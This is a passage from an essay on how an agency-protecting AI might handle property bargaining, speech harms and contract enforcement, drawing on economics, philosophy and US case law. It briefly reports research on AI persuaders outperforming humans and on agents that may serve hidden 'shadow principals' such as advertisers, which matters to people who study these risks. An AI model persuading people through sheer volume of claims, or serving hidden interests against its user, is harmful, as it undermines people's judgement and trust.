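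For the field, with the right in the neighbour's hands and a price p, that product is:

(10 − p) × (p − 6)

The product of the two sides' gains is 3 at a price of 7, 4 at 8 and 3 at 9, so the price under Nash's rule is 8. The economist Rasmusen gives a more intuitive reason for equal splits: whoever has the bigger share loses more if talks break down, and so has less reason to be tough.

Nash's rule doesn't always divide the money equally. Suppose the builder is well off, but the neighbour is short of cash and values the first part of any gain most, so a gain of 4 is only twice as good as a gain of 1. The price then falls to about 7.33, because the neighbour has more to fear from ending up without a deal. Under the rule, a person in a weaker bargaining position gets less. That makes it a reasonable way to predict what bargainers will do, but an AI would need a separate argument to treat it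 as fair.

An AI could pick other disagreement points. Suppose it announced that it would toss a coin for the right if talks failed. The builder could then expect 5 without a deal, and the neighbour 3. A deal would add only 2 to their combined total, and if they split that equally, the builder would pay the neighbour 4. The builder would still build the house, but the neighbour would end up with 4 less, and the builder with 4 more, than if the AI had required the neighbour's consent. The AI would have caused this shift without favouring either of them by name.

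### Empty pockets and two hundred vetoes

The theorem's prediction that people will use the land in the same way no matter who first holds the right to it also fails when one of them is poor. As Medema states the theorem, the prediction holds only if wealth doesn't limit people's ability to show how much they value something and, roughly, if having more money doesn't change how much they would pay for things like open land. Popular versions leave out these conditions.

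Suppose the neighbour has walked in the field for forty years and wouldn't give that up for less than 12, but has only 3 in savings. If the neighbour holds the right, the builder's best offer of 10 isn't enough and the field stays open. If the builder holds the right, the neighbour can offer only 3 and the builder builds the house. Economists would call both results efficient, since in neither case is there a further trade that both people would accept, so the AI can't use efficiency to choose between them. Leaving the matter to bargaining would give people influence in proportion to their money, and Cohen's argument implies that money already determines much of what they are free to do.

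The number of owners also matters. Suppose the field belongs to the two hundred villagers, each of whom values it at 0.03, for a total of 6. The builder could pay every villager their full valuation and still have 4 left. But if each has a veto and asks for 0.06, the total comes to 12 and the deal collapses. Economists use the term "hold-outs" for people who delay a deal to get more out of it. If the builder has the right instead, the villagers may fail to buy it even if they value the field at 14 altogether, because each would be tempted to let the others raise the money.

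### Consent or compensation

The AI could get around hold-outs by letting the builder go ahead without permission and pay compensation. Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972) gave lawyers a two-stage framework for this choice, as *Who Owns What?* explains. The law first decides who holds an entitlement, such as a resident's entitlement to clean air or a polluter's to pollute, and then decides how to protect it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement has to buy it at a price its holder accepts. Under a liability rule, they may take it if they pay a price that a court or another outsider sets. The law can also make an entitlement inalienable, so that its holder may not sell it.

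These rules divide the value of the house very differently, although the builder ends up building it in every case:

| Rule for the field | Builder ends up with | Neighbour ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Builder needs the neighbour's consent | 2 | 8 |
| Builder may go ahead after paying an assessed value of 6 | 4 | 6 |
| AI tosses a coin if talks fail | 6 | 4 |
| Builder may build without paying | 10 | 0 |

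Truth on the Market's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* gives the usual advice to require consent when a thing is hard to value and bargaining is easy, and to allow paid override when its value is clearer and bargaining is difficult. For the village, paid override would solve the hold-out problem, since the builder would owe each villager 0.03 and nobody could ask for more. Governments use the same method when they compel people to sell land for a road.

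But paid override protects the value of a thing to its owner better than it protects the owner's choice. If an assessor values the field at 6 and the neighbour wouldn't have sold for less than 12, the neighbour loses both the field and the power to refuse. For marriages and bodies, almost everyone would insist on consent, however generous the compensation. Paid override also requires someone to estimate what people's options are worth to them. Heitzig and Potham's AI has no information about what anyone wants, so it would be poorly equipped to set the price. That gives an AI that protects agency a practical reason to require consent for most things and leave compulsory purchase to courts and governments.

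### Could AI agents make bargaining cheap?

Paid override would be less necessary if two hundred people could negotiate as easily as two. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, a 2025 essay by a policy researcher at Google DeepMind writing in a personal capacity, proposes using AI to make this possible. Each person would have an AI agent with detailed information about their preferences, which would negotiate with millions of other agents. The agent of a parent whose child had asthma would quote a high price for diesel lorries to use the street, and a lorry's agent would compare it with the cost of another route. If a neighbour in labour needed to get to hospital, everyone's agents would lower their prices to clear the way.

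Krier calls the choice of initial rights constitutional and doesn't claim that bargaining replaces it. He accepts that this choice affects who ends up richer, and he would start from existing law and let democratic politics revise it. The state would enforce contracts and prohibit things that nobody should be able to buy, such as the release of a pathogen. He suggests public vouchers for AI agents to help poorer people. A voucher would give the neighbour a negotiator as skilled as the builder's, but the neighbour would still have only 3 to offer.

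Krier's proposal for dealing with hold-outs works less well than he suggests. Homeowners would pool their agents, and each would privately enter the lowest payment they would accept. The software would then make the developer a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Everyone would receive the same price, which is supposed to remove any gain from exaggerating. Suppose nine households would accept 0.5 each, a tenth needs 2, and the developer has 10 to spend. Paying each household its own figure would cost 6.5, which the developer could afford, but then every household would gain by exaggerating. Paying everyone the common price of 2 would cost 20, which is more than the developer has. The tenth household could also still raise the common price by exaggerating, because its figure sets that price.

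Faster agents can't fully solve this problem, because it comes from people keeping their valuations private. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and either might value the item more, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Agents could avoid this by proving to each other how much their users value the item, but many people would object to letting software certify how much they care about things.

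Krier's other remedy is to tax the price people name, which would make exaggerating expensive but would cost honest people money too. At a 5% annual rate, the neighbour who honestly wants 12 for the field would owe 0.6 a year and run out of savings after five years.

Krier also proposes two kinds of negotiation. People would settle commercial matters, such as delivery routes, with money, and community values, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by equal votes. It can be hard to choose between these methods. Krier lists neighbourhood character as a matter for equal votes, but in his example of an ugly building in a residential area, the developer buys the residents' agreement. The builder could win the field by paying enough, but could lose it in a vote because most villagers enjoy the view. Somebody has to choose the method, and that choice may settle the dispute.

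There is little evidence yet about how such markets would work. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to reduce the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, but also to create congestion and make prices less transparent. They say the net effect on welfare remains an empirical question. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) note that an agent may also serve "shadow principals", such as its developer or advertisers. If the company behind the neighbour's agent earned a commission on every sale, the agent might be too willing to sell.

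Krier's proposal looks most useful for small, frequent conflicts over noise, parking and deliveries, where people have roughly similar means and already accept who holds which right. Many of these conflicts are currently settled by a crude rule or have no rule at all, and easier bargaining could improve on both. The proposal would help much less with the field if the builder and the neighbour disagree about who should have to pay whom.

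### Stars that nobody owns yet

Krier can start from centuries of law because almost everything on Earth already has an owner or a government. Other star systems have neither. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes how letting people keep whatever they managed to grab and defend might give them a reason to launch probes as early and as fast as possible, perhaps burning up much of what they were racing to claim. It suggests that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI that enforces a short universal code. This "nightwatchman" would stop colonies from seizing resources that belong to others, destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. It would have to be nearby because news of a conquest could take millions of years to reach the next galaxy.

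A nightwatchman AI can protect people's property only if someone has already decided who owns what. First come, first served would reward whoever got there fastest. Locke's proviso would require anyone who claims a resource to leave enough and as good for others, but a fast-growing civilisation might eventually run short of reachable stars. The last claim would then break the proviso, and so would the claim before it, because it left too little for the next person, and so on back to the first. An auction would favour whoever was rich when it was held. Equal shares, which Steiner's theory supports, would require a decision about who gets one, including whether people not yet born and possibly digital minds do. Forethought leaves open what mix of democracy, markets and AI advice should determine how people use these resources.

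Bargaining can't settle who should control an unclaimed galaxy, because the parties have no agreed fallback if talks fail. On Earth, negotiators can usually fall back on existing borders and property titles. In the case of the galaxy, the result would depend on whether the nightwatchmen let everyone race to claim it, kept everyone at home or handed out shares, and each of these would favour different people. A government with fast rockets, for example, would have little reason to compromise if failure meant a race.

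Forethought suggests delaying the probes until people have had time to reflect on the code. This would resemble Kant's provisional acquisition, with everyone holding back until an authority could decide for all of them. A delay would hurt some people more than others, but unlike a race, it would let later generations change the decision. The nightwatchmen might be harder to change. Forethought acknowledges that a bad code could become permanent and that a shared bug could affect every colony at once. It says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only the narrow code.

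## When does one person's speech reduce another's agency?

People talk about the future of a field before they settle it by bargaining, in court or at a meeting, and that talk can change who wins. Most of this influence is harmless, and people could hardly form aims if nobody told them anything. But some speech takes options away from others, and an AI that protects agency has to identify that speech.

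### Six ways to win a meeting

Suppose the two hundred villagers who own the field will meet next week to decide whether to allow a house on it. The builder could try to win in several ways.

| What the builder does | What somebody loses | What an AI would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Plays loud music whenever the neighbour speaks | The neighbour loses an audience | How much of a hearing each speaker should get |
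| Threatens to burn the barn of anyone who votes no | Villagers can't safely vote as they wish | Whether the builder is serious |
| Says, falsely, that the soil is poisonous | Villagers vote for something they don't want | What is true, and whether the builder knew it |
| Reveals that the neighbour once had a breakdown | The neighbour loses control over who knows | Whether this is the villagers' business |
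| Puts up posters saying the neighbour's religious group doesn't belong in the village | Members of the group may be afraid to attend | How those members can expect others to treat them |
| Argues honestly that the village needs houses | The neighbour loses votes | Whether people changed their minds for reasons of their own |

The neighbour's chance of keeping the field open can fall in every row, and the honest argument may reduce it more than the lie. So an AI has to know how the loss came about to tell these cases apart, because the size of the loss doesn't distinguish them.

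Threats and lies are the easiest kinds of speech to identify as harmful, because they work against the hearer's own aims. A threatened villager can still vote no or keep the barn, but can't count on doing both. A villager who believes the lie about the soil may vote for the house to remove a danger that doesn't exist.

Disclosure is a harder case because the story may be true. Moore (2021) argues in *Free Speech, Privacy, and Autonomy* that autonomy supports privacy as well as speech, and that the speech people need for self-government doesn't have to include details that violate anyone's privacy. That seems right about the breakdown, but if the secret were that a rival developer was paying the neighbour, the villagers would have a good claim to hear it.

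Drowning out other speakers raises a different difficulty, because all speakers compete for attention and most lose some. The legal scholar Robert Post objects to state attempts to enrich public debate because he thinks citizens should decide for themselves what they hear. *Autonomy and Democracy* replies that people can choose autonomously within some external limits on their options, so some regulation is acceptable. This would justify turning off the music, but an AI couldn't use it to work out how much attention the neighbour deserves.

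An AI that tried to get every case right would have to listen to nearly everything people say to each other and guess at their motives. People tend to speak more carefully when somebody might intervene, so the monitoring could take away more agency than it protects. In most cases the AI should probably wait for a complaint, although someone who has been skilfully manipulated may never make one.

### Should hearers be the judges?

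In *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued for letting hearers decide for themselves. Under his principle, as lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe it, two kinds of harm can't help to justify a legal restriction on speech. One is the harm of coming to believe something false because of what somebody said. The other is the harm that hearers do when the speech merely led them to think a harmful act was worth doing.

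Scanlon starts from the idea that a government has legitimate authority only if citizens can accept it while regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. Such people must see themselves as sovereign in deciding what to believe and in weighing reasons for action. They can agree to obey laws they dislike, but they can't let the government decide that an argument is too misleading for them to hear. The state may therefore punish a villager who burns a barn, but not a pamphleteer who convinced him that doing so was justified.

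The principle covers speech that gives people reasons to act, but not speech that gives them the means. Scanlon imagined an inventor who hands out leaflets explaining how to make nerve gas in a kitchen, and thought the state would be justified in stopping him. He also made exceptions for situations where people can't think properly, such as a panic in a theatre.

Scanlon gave up the strict version in *Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression* (1979). It excluded too much, because it did not let a government cite the false beliefs that deceptive advertising causes as a reason to ban it. It also treated autonomy only as a limit on what governments may do. If autonomy is an ability to judge well for oneself, some restrictions might strengthen it, and a theory that values autonomy should at least count that in their favour. Scanlon proposed weighing the interests of speakers, audiences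 and bystanders instead. Audiences have an interest in good conditions for forming beliefs, as well as in hearing what they want to hear. He still supported very strong protection for political speech, partly because governments are biased judges of it.

Godfrey-Smith (2026) uses Scanlon's early argument to support wide tolerance of expression, while acknowledging that Scanlon has mostly disowned it. In *Comment on Baker's autonomy and free speech*, Scanlon still ranks theories based on autonomy above those based on democracy, though he thinks his own autonomy-based theory was mistaken in important respects.

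The argument about biased judges may be the most useful part for an AI, because voters can remove a government but couldn't remove a very capable AI that filtered what they heard.

### Which meaning of autonomy?

Susan Brison, in *The Autonomy Defense of Free Speech* (1998), objected that defenders of free speech use "autonomy" in several senses, which support different limits on speech. If autonomy means freedom from government interference, every restriction on speech reduces it, but so do speed limits, so this sense gives speech no special protection. If it means rational self-government, the state may have reason to stop deception and other influences that bypass people's judgement. If it means having a good range of options, racist abuse that drives people out of jobs or public life can also reduce it. Brison argued that none of the usual accounts of autonomy justifies protecting hate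 speech.

In *Free speech and autonomy*, Williams locates autonomy in the stories people tell about their lives rather than in their choices. On that view, a villager whom everybody treats as a stereotype might lose autonomy without losing any options.

C. Edwin Baker, a legal scholar who defended very wide protection for speech, replied by treating two of these senses differently. One is what he called formal autonomy, a person's authority to make decisions about themselves, including what to say. The other is people's actual capacity to lead the lives they want. In *Autonomy and Free Speech*, Baker lets legislators promote this capacity only within a constitutional limit set by formal autonomy. So a government could fund schools and libraries to help people think for themselves, but couldn't silence a bigot for the same purpose. Baker admits that his choice of formal autonomy is "in a sense,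 simply stipulated" and needs a defence.

Agency defined as an effective capacity is much closer to Baker's second sense. An AI that only tried to increase this capacity would have a reason to silence a speaker whenever doing so would let the audience do more. To respect the speaker's authority as well, the AI would need a separate constraint, justified on other grounds.

### Can speech stop other people from speaking?

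Sometimes both sides of a dispute can appeal to free speech. Rae Langton argued in *Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts* (1993) that pornography may silence women. She drew on J. L. Austin, who distinguished uttering words from the act a person performs in uttering them, such as warning or refusing, and from the effects that follow.

Suppose the neighbour wants to refuse an offer for some land. Somebody could gag the neighbour, which would prevent the words. The builder could hear the refusal and dig anyway, which would prevent its intended effect. Or everybody in the village might believe that "no" is just how people open a negotiation. Then nobody would recognise the neighbour's "no" as a refusal, however often they said it. Langton calls this last case illocutionary disablement. She argued that pornography might do the same to women's sexual refusals if it taught men that "no" doesn't mean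 no. Whether it does is partly an empirical question.

In *Freedom of Speech Acts?* (1995), Daniel Jacobson replied that freedom of speech protects people's ability to say things but doesn't guarantee that an audience will take them as intended. He also objected that if a man's failure to recognise a woman's "no" means she hasn't refused, that seems to weaken the case for calling what follows rape.

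Jennifer Hornsby and Langton answered the second objection in 1998 by pointing out that failing to refuse isn't the same as consenting. The first objection is stronger, because a right to have other people understand one's words correctly would be a right over what happens in their heads. An AI could fully enforce that right only by controlling how people interpret each other.

An AI can help without banning the films, jokes or customs that caused the misunderstanding. It could require a clear yes before anyone starts digging, so that a misunderstood "no" doesn't harm the neighbour. It could also tell the builder plainly that the neighbour meant no. These remedies work for transactions that the AI can check, but they help much less in a private bedroom.

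### Posters in the village square

Jeremy Waldron's *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012) defends laws against speech such as posters and leaflets that tell a minority it doesn't belong. Waldron argues that in a decent society, people can go to work, use the shops and send their children to school without wondering whether others will accept them. He calls this assurance and regards it as a public good, which everybody helps to supply by treating others as members in good standing. He objects to the posters because they damage this assurance and show other bigots that they have company, not because they hurt people's feelings.

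A villager who no longer has this assurance may skip the meeting even if nobody would have attacked them. They are still allowed to attend, but their effective capacity to take part has fallen. A single poster may contribute very little to this loss, and Waldron is concerned with the combined effect of many, so it is hard for an AI to attribute the loss to any one speaker.

Ronald Dworkin (2009) defended wider protection with an argument about legitimacy. Suppose the village adopts a rule against refusing to serve members of the minority. According to Dworkin, the village may force a bigot to obey the rule only if he had a fair chance to argue against it. If the village silenced people like him beforehand, it has lost some of its right to make him obey. Protecting his speech therefore helps to justify the laws that protect the minority from discrimination.

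Waldron replied that hate speech laws can leave bigots free to oppose such a rule in moderate language, and that legitimacy comes in degrees. This reply works if the law targets only the abuse. But some people's opinion is simply that a group doesn't belong, and no polite version of it would satisfy the law. Dworkin's argument also has a gap, because villagers who are too frightened to attend haven't had a fair chance to argue either.

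An AI could resolve part of this conflict by escorting people to the meeting if they want it and stopping anyone who attacks them. It would then have less reason to take down the posters. But the assurance Waldron describes comes from how other villagers behave, so the AI's protection wouldn't make anyone welcome at the meeting.

### Rules that ignore the message

US courts already use a rule for speech that is meant to be neutral. When a law depends on what people say, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Few laws pass this test. Courts apply a gentler test to content-neutral laws, such as limits on the size of signs or the volume of music. They are most hostile to laws that favour one viewpoint over another.

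The U.S. Supreme Court's *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) applied this rule to a small church in Arizona. The church owned no building, so it held services in schools and other borrowed places and put up 15 to 20 signs each weekend saying where to go. The town limited these signs to 6 square feet and allowed them only from 12 hours before the event until one hour after it. Political signs could be up to 32 square feet and stay up for months around an election, while ideological signs could be up to 20 square feet and stay up indefinitely.

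The majority held that the town's lack of hostility to the church didn't matter. The law was content based because an official had to read a sign to know which limits applied, and a later official who disliked the church could use the law against it. The town said its limits preserved its appearance and prevented accidents. The Court struck down the law because the town allowed larger signs of other kinds that caused the same problems.

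All nine justices agreed that the town should lose, but three objected to such a strict rule. Justice Kagan pointed out that many towns exempt signs such as "Hidden Driveway" from their limits, and that these sensible exemptions also depend on content. Justice Breyer gave drug labels and financial disclosures as further examples of regulation that depends on content, and preferred to treat content discrimination as a rule of thumb in most cases.

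The rule is attractive because an AI could enforce a limit on loudspeakers without knowing whether the speaker was right. But an AI can't stop fraud or threats without looking at content. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Chiles v. Salazar* notes that the Court makes exceptions for fraud, defamation and "fighting words", and somebody had to judge that those kinds of speech deserve less protection.

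Content-neutral rules can also affect people very unequally. The majority in *Reed* said that the town could go a long way towards banning all signs on public property. Such a ban would barely affect a church with its own building and noticeboard, but it would take away the cheapest way for the church in that case to tell people where to find it. In 1984, the Court upheld a ban on camping in Washington parks that stopped demonstrators from sleeping there to draw attention to homelessness. The ban applied to everyone, but few other people needed to sleep in a park to express their views.

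Judges can also disagree about whether a rule is aimed at speech. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a counsellor who used only talk therapy challenged a Colorado law that barred counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity but allowed them to support a client's gender transition. By eight votes to one, the Court held that the law, as applied to her, discriminated by viewpoint and needed stricter review. Stohr's *Supreme Court Rules Against LGBTQ ‘Conversion Therapy’ Ban* quotes Justice Jackson's objection that the counsellor "is providing therapy to minors as a licensed health-care professional". The Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* argues that the decision's consequences fall most heavily on LGBTQ youth. Each side's view of the case depended largely on whether it saw a counsellor's words as opinion or treatment, a question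 that content neutrality can't settle.

### What if an AI does the persuading?

The arguments for letting listeners judge speech for themselves were developed when the speakers were human. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how much it matters whether the speaker is human, in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The table shows how many points their ratings changed, compared with those of people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

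| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Another eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, didn't significantly improve their results. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

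The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across the groups of persuaders in the first two experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. This suggests that the AI's advantage came largely from the quantity of its claims, but the limit changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

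None of this weakens the builder's claim to argue for the house, and a builder who writes badly may have a good reason to use an AI. But that claim doesn't extend to every means of amplification. Before *Reed*, the Supreme Court treated a ban on outside sound systems at a city-owned music venue as content neutral. A speed limit on AI persuaders would be a similar rule, and an AI could enforce it without judging anybody's opinions. The drawback is that people felt they learned less from the slower AI and rated its arguments as weaker. Letting each villager set the pace or end the conversation would protect them with less loss of information.

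The study has more bearing on the listener's position. Making thirty-seven claims in fifteen minutes isn't necessarily manipulative, but few people could check that many. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied was almost uncorrelated with the share of claims that were false (r = 0.05). Scanlon's early argument concerns who has the authority to judge, so it doesn't depend on people judging well. But an AI that protects effective capacity has to consider how badly people judge, which gives it a reason to offer villagers a fact-check and tell them whom a persuader works for. Disclosure alone may not protect listeners much, because earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

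The size of the danger is uncertain. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and villagers may trust a friend more than any software. The effects also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But the village votes next week, so the effect may have little time to fade. Among people who started out opposed to a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to different groups of humans. A difference half that size could decide a close vote.

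Giving the builder and the neighbour equally capable AI persuaders might not make the contest fair. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying them could still tilt it by deciding which positions their models will argue for. If a model would write a case for the house but not for the meadow, its developer could affect the vote without speaking to a villager.

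## Which agreements should the AI enforce?

Suppose the builder's AI persuades the neighbour to promise to give up part of the field. In the experiments on AI persuasion, most of the effect had faded about ten months later, but a promise can last much longer. If the neighbour then wants to back out, an AI that protects agency has to decide whether to enforce the promise.

### A roof in winter, a strip of land in spring

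The neighbour's roof leaks, and they have no money. The builder offers to mend it in December in return for a strip of the field in April. If nobody will enforce the deal, the builder may refuse to start, fearing that the neighbour will keep the strip once the roof is mended. An enforceable promise lets the neighbour get the roof mended, but only because it removes their choice to keep the strip in April. People who can't make binding promises lose such opportunities. For example, lenders usually turn children away because a child can cancel most contracts.

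An AI that maximised Heitzig and Potham's aggregate power could easily get this wrong. Suppose that by April the builder has 3 bits and the neighbour has 2, and handing over the strip would move one bit from the neighbour to the builder. With ξ at 1, the total penalty would rise from 0.375 to 0.5625, so the AI would let the neighbour keep the strip, even though the builder has already mended the roof. As with the stolen van, the AI would have a reason to enforce the agreement only if other people heard about the case and became less willing to make deals.

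Heitzig and Potham's proof in favour of commitments covers only an AI that commits to doing what it would have done anyway. It doesn't cover an AI that commits in December to enforcing the deal in April, because without the commitment the AI would choose not to enforce it. Promises between people are also most useful when the person making them will later be tempted to break them. So the proof supports an AI that announces its enforcement policy in advance, but doesn't establish which promises that policy should cover.

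### Selling oneself

The extreme case is a contract in which an adult sells themselves into slavery. Mill thought neither law nor public opinion should enforce it. He argued that we leave people's voluntary choices alone out of regard for their liberty, and that people who sell themselves give up all future use of it in a single act. He concluded that a principle of freedom can't require that a person be "free not to be free".

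Mill also gave a less famous argument, which seems stronger. If someone stays in a hard job that they could leave, that is evidence that they find it bearable, but a slave's staying isn't evidence of this because the slave can't leave. Mill recognised that this argument applies well beyond slavery, but he accepted that ordinary life constantly requires people to consent to some limits on their freedom. He didn't say exactly where those limits should stop.

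Nozick took the opposite view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, that a free system would let people sell themselves. LibreTexts' *Anarchy State and Utopia (Robert Nozick)* points out that he was rejecting the inalienable rights that Locke and most later academic libertarians defended. If people own their bodies in the same way they own a van, it is hard to see why they couldn't sell their bodies too.

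David Ellerman once defended Nozick's conclusion satirically, under a pseudonym. *The Libertarian Case for Slavery (A Spoof on Nozick)* explains that he wanted to show how weak the usual liberal objections are if one accepts that people may rent themselves out by the hour. In his serious work, Ellerman argues that people can't transfer their agency even if they want to. A worker who helps an employer rob a bank is still responsible for the robbery, and so is a slave who helps an owner rob one. Unlike the buyer of a van, who can just drive it away, the buyer of a person has to rely on that person continuing to decide to obey. An AI that enforced the sale would therefore be using force to make up for a transfer of agency that never happened.

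Joel Feinberg takes a position between Mill's and Nozick's in *Harm to Self* (1986). He held that adults are sovereign over their own lives, so a fully voluntary choice deserves respect even if it destroys the person's later freedom. But the state must be confident that the choice is voluntary, and more so when the harm is more serious and irreversible. He argued that the state may refuse to enforce any slavery contract, because tests of voluntariness are unreliable and a mistake would be terrible.

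Feinberg's argument becomes weaker as the tests improve. A very capable AI might talk to the seller for months and become almost certain that the choice was informed and uncoerced. Mill's argument about evidence would still apply, because a sincere decision at thirty is weak evidence of whether the same person will find slavery bearable at fifty. An AI that protects agency also has to care about the fifty-year-old's capacity to choose.

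The aggregate power formula gives a stranger answer because it doesn't take consent into account. With ξ at 1, Heitzig and Potham's protection for a person's last choice holds against a single buyer but can fail when two people gain. If the price were large enough and the seller gave it to two children, the AI would therefore favour the sale, and would favour it just as much if the seller had refused.

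An AI can refuse to enforce slavery contracts without stopping anyone from serving a master for as long as they want. It only has to refuse to bring them back if they leave. This does take an option away from someone who wants to sell themselves, since few buyers would pay much for a slave who was free to leave, but that person can still leave at any point in their life.

### Asking twice

For less extreme decisions, an AI could ask people to confirm. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a person wants the AI to do either A or B, and makes a mistake 10% of the time, both when giving the order and each time the AI asks for confirmation. If any answer doesn't match the order, they start again. Each step costs a little time, so the model multiplies the value of success by a discount factor of 0.99 per step. Their formula gives these results:

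| Orders the AI requires, including the first | Chance that it finally does the wrong thing | Person's capability to get what they want |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.891 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.964 |
| 3 | 0.14% | 0.958 |

Two orders are best. A third would prevent nearly all the remaining errors, but 27% of attempts would contain a mismatch and have to start again. If the person minded delay less, with a discount factor of 0.999, three would be best. As people make more mistakes, the best number of orders first rises and then falls, because they more often fail to confirm orders that were correct.

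The AI would ask equally often whatever the stakes, whether about a sandwich or the sale of a house. Heitzig and Potham get this result by assuming that the AI gives no weight to what the person can do afterwards. They note separately that delaying an irreversible action leaves the person able to choose for longer. An AI that gave more weight to later choices would count that in favour of waiting.

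In the model, each mistake is also independent of the last. That is realistic for a slip of the tongue, but somebody who is drunk, infatuated or frightened of a lender will probably give the same wrong answer a minute later. A cooling-off period works better for them. British consumers, for instance, have 14 days to cancel many online purchases.

The result concerns one person and an AI, so nobody else loses anything when the person hesitates. If the builder buys tiles after the neighbour's first yes, each further question to the neighbour puts the builder's money at risk, and once the roof is finished they can't simply start again. Mill thought that people who encourage someone to make plans based on their conduct take on new moral obligations, which can be overridden but not ignored. The AI should therefore ask its questions early and tell the builder not to buy anything until the neighbour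 has answered.

### Performance, damages or free withdrawal

Suppose the neighbour agrees to sell the whole field to the builder for £8,000. It is worth £10,000 to the builder, who spends £1,000 on drawings. Before the sale goes through, the neighbour's mother falls ill and wants to spend her last summers there, which makes the field worth £13,000 to the neighbour. The AI could make the neighbour hand over the field, let them keep it but make them pay damages, or let them withdraw without paying anything.

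| Remedy | Builder | Neighbour | Whose options it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Gets the field and gains £1,000 overall | Gets £8,000 and loses the field | The builder's, including the option to refuse a release |
| Damages of £2,000 | Gains £1,000 overall but gets no field | Keeps the field and pays £2,000 | The neighbour's, at a price |
| Free withdrawal | Loses the £1,000 spent on drawings | Keeps the field and pays nothing | The neighbour's present choice |

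Even if the AI enforces performance, the neighbour could keep the field by buying a release from the builder. The neighbour would pay up to £5,000 for one, and the builder would accept anything above £2,000. But the builder would have to agree, whereas with damages the neighbour can pay and keep the field without the builder's consent.

Letting the neighbour withdraw at any time would have hurt them earlier, even though it looks kindest to them now. A builder who knew the neighbour could leave wouldn't have paid for drawings, and might not have offered £8,000. Free withdrawal would also make it harder for everyone else in the village to get paid for a promise.

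When someone breaks a contract, common-law courts usually award damages. They often order performance for land, because no two plots are the same, but they rarely order anyone to carry out personal services. Protecting agency is a good reason for this difference. Someone who has to hand over a field can still decide how to spend the day, while a singer who has to sing can't. Mill came close to the same view when he wrote that perhaps only contracts about money or money's worth should allow no retraction. He discussed Wilhelm von Humboldt's proposals that contracts for personal services should bind people only for a limited time, and that either spouse should be able to end a marriage.

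Mill thought that another person's reliance on such a relationship should hardly affect someone's legal freedom to leave it, but matters greatly to whether leaving is right. An AI could follow him by letting people leave while telling them honestly how leaving will affect others, including any children.

Damages can also trap people. If the neighbour had no savings and the AI took the £2,000 out of their future wages, they might have to work for years to pay for keeping the field. Under the court system, people can avoid paying some debts because suing is expensive and bankruptcy wipes out many debts. An AI that collected every debt would enforce contracts much more harshly than the people who signed them probably expected.

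### When is consent free?

Even a promise that somebody confirms ten times may come from desperation. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), the lawyer and economist Robert Hale argued that property law puts pressure on every bargain. A hungry man without property may not eat somebody else's bread without the owner's consent. To get that consent he needs money, and to get money he usually has to work on an employer's terms. No law requires him to take the job, but he may go hungry if he refuses, because property law bars him from taking food he can't pay for.

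Hale thought that workers also coerce employers, by threatening to withhold labour they need. He argued that almost every bargain involves pressure on both sides, and that the law decides how much each side can apply. He didn't conclude that all contracts are invalid. If an AI guards the bakery from a hungry man and then enforces the labour contract he signs, it has helped to produce his consent.

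Nozick defines freedom in terms of rights, so on his view an employer who withholds a job doesn't force anyone to do anything. Yet he held in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that taxing wages is on a par with forced labour. Cohen's objection that this view of freedom is circular applies here too, because a view that takes property rights for granted can't justify the rules that Hale criticised.

Nozick's earlier essay *Coercion* (1969) gives a more useful test for everyday contracts. A proposal is a threat if it would make the other person worse off than they'd be in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer if it would make them better off. His hardest case is an owner who beats a slave every morning and promises to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does an extra task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave.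 Nozick suggested using whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, so the slave faces a threat. This gives the right answer, but only after somebody has decided how the owner ought to behave.

Anthony Kronman argued in *Contract Law and Distributive Justice* (1980) that contract law can't avoid such judgements. In nearly every exchange, one side has some advantage, such as better information, greater wealth or more patience. Forbidding all of these advantages would end trade, and allowing all of them would permit fraud and violence. Requiring the exchange to be voluntary doesn't help, because someone still has to decide which advantages make it involuntary.

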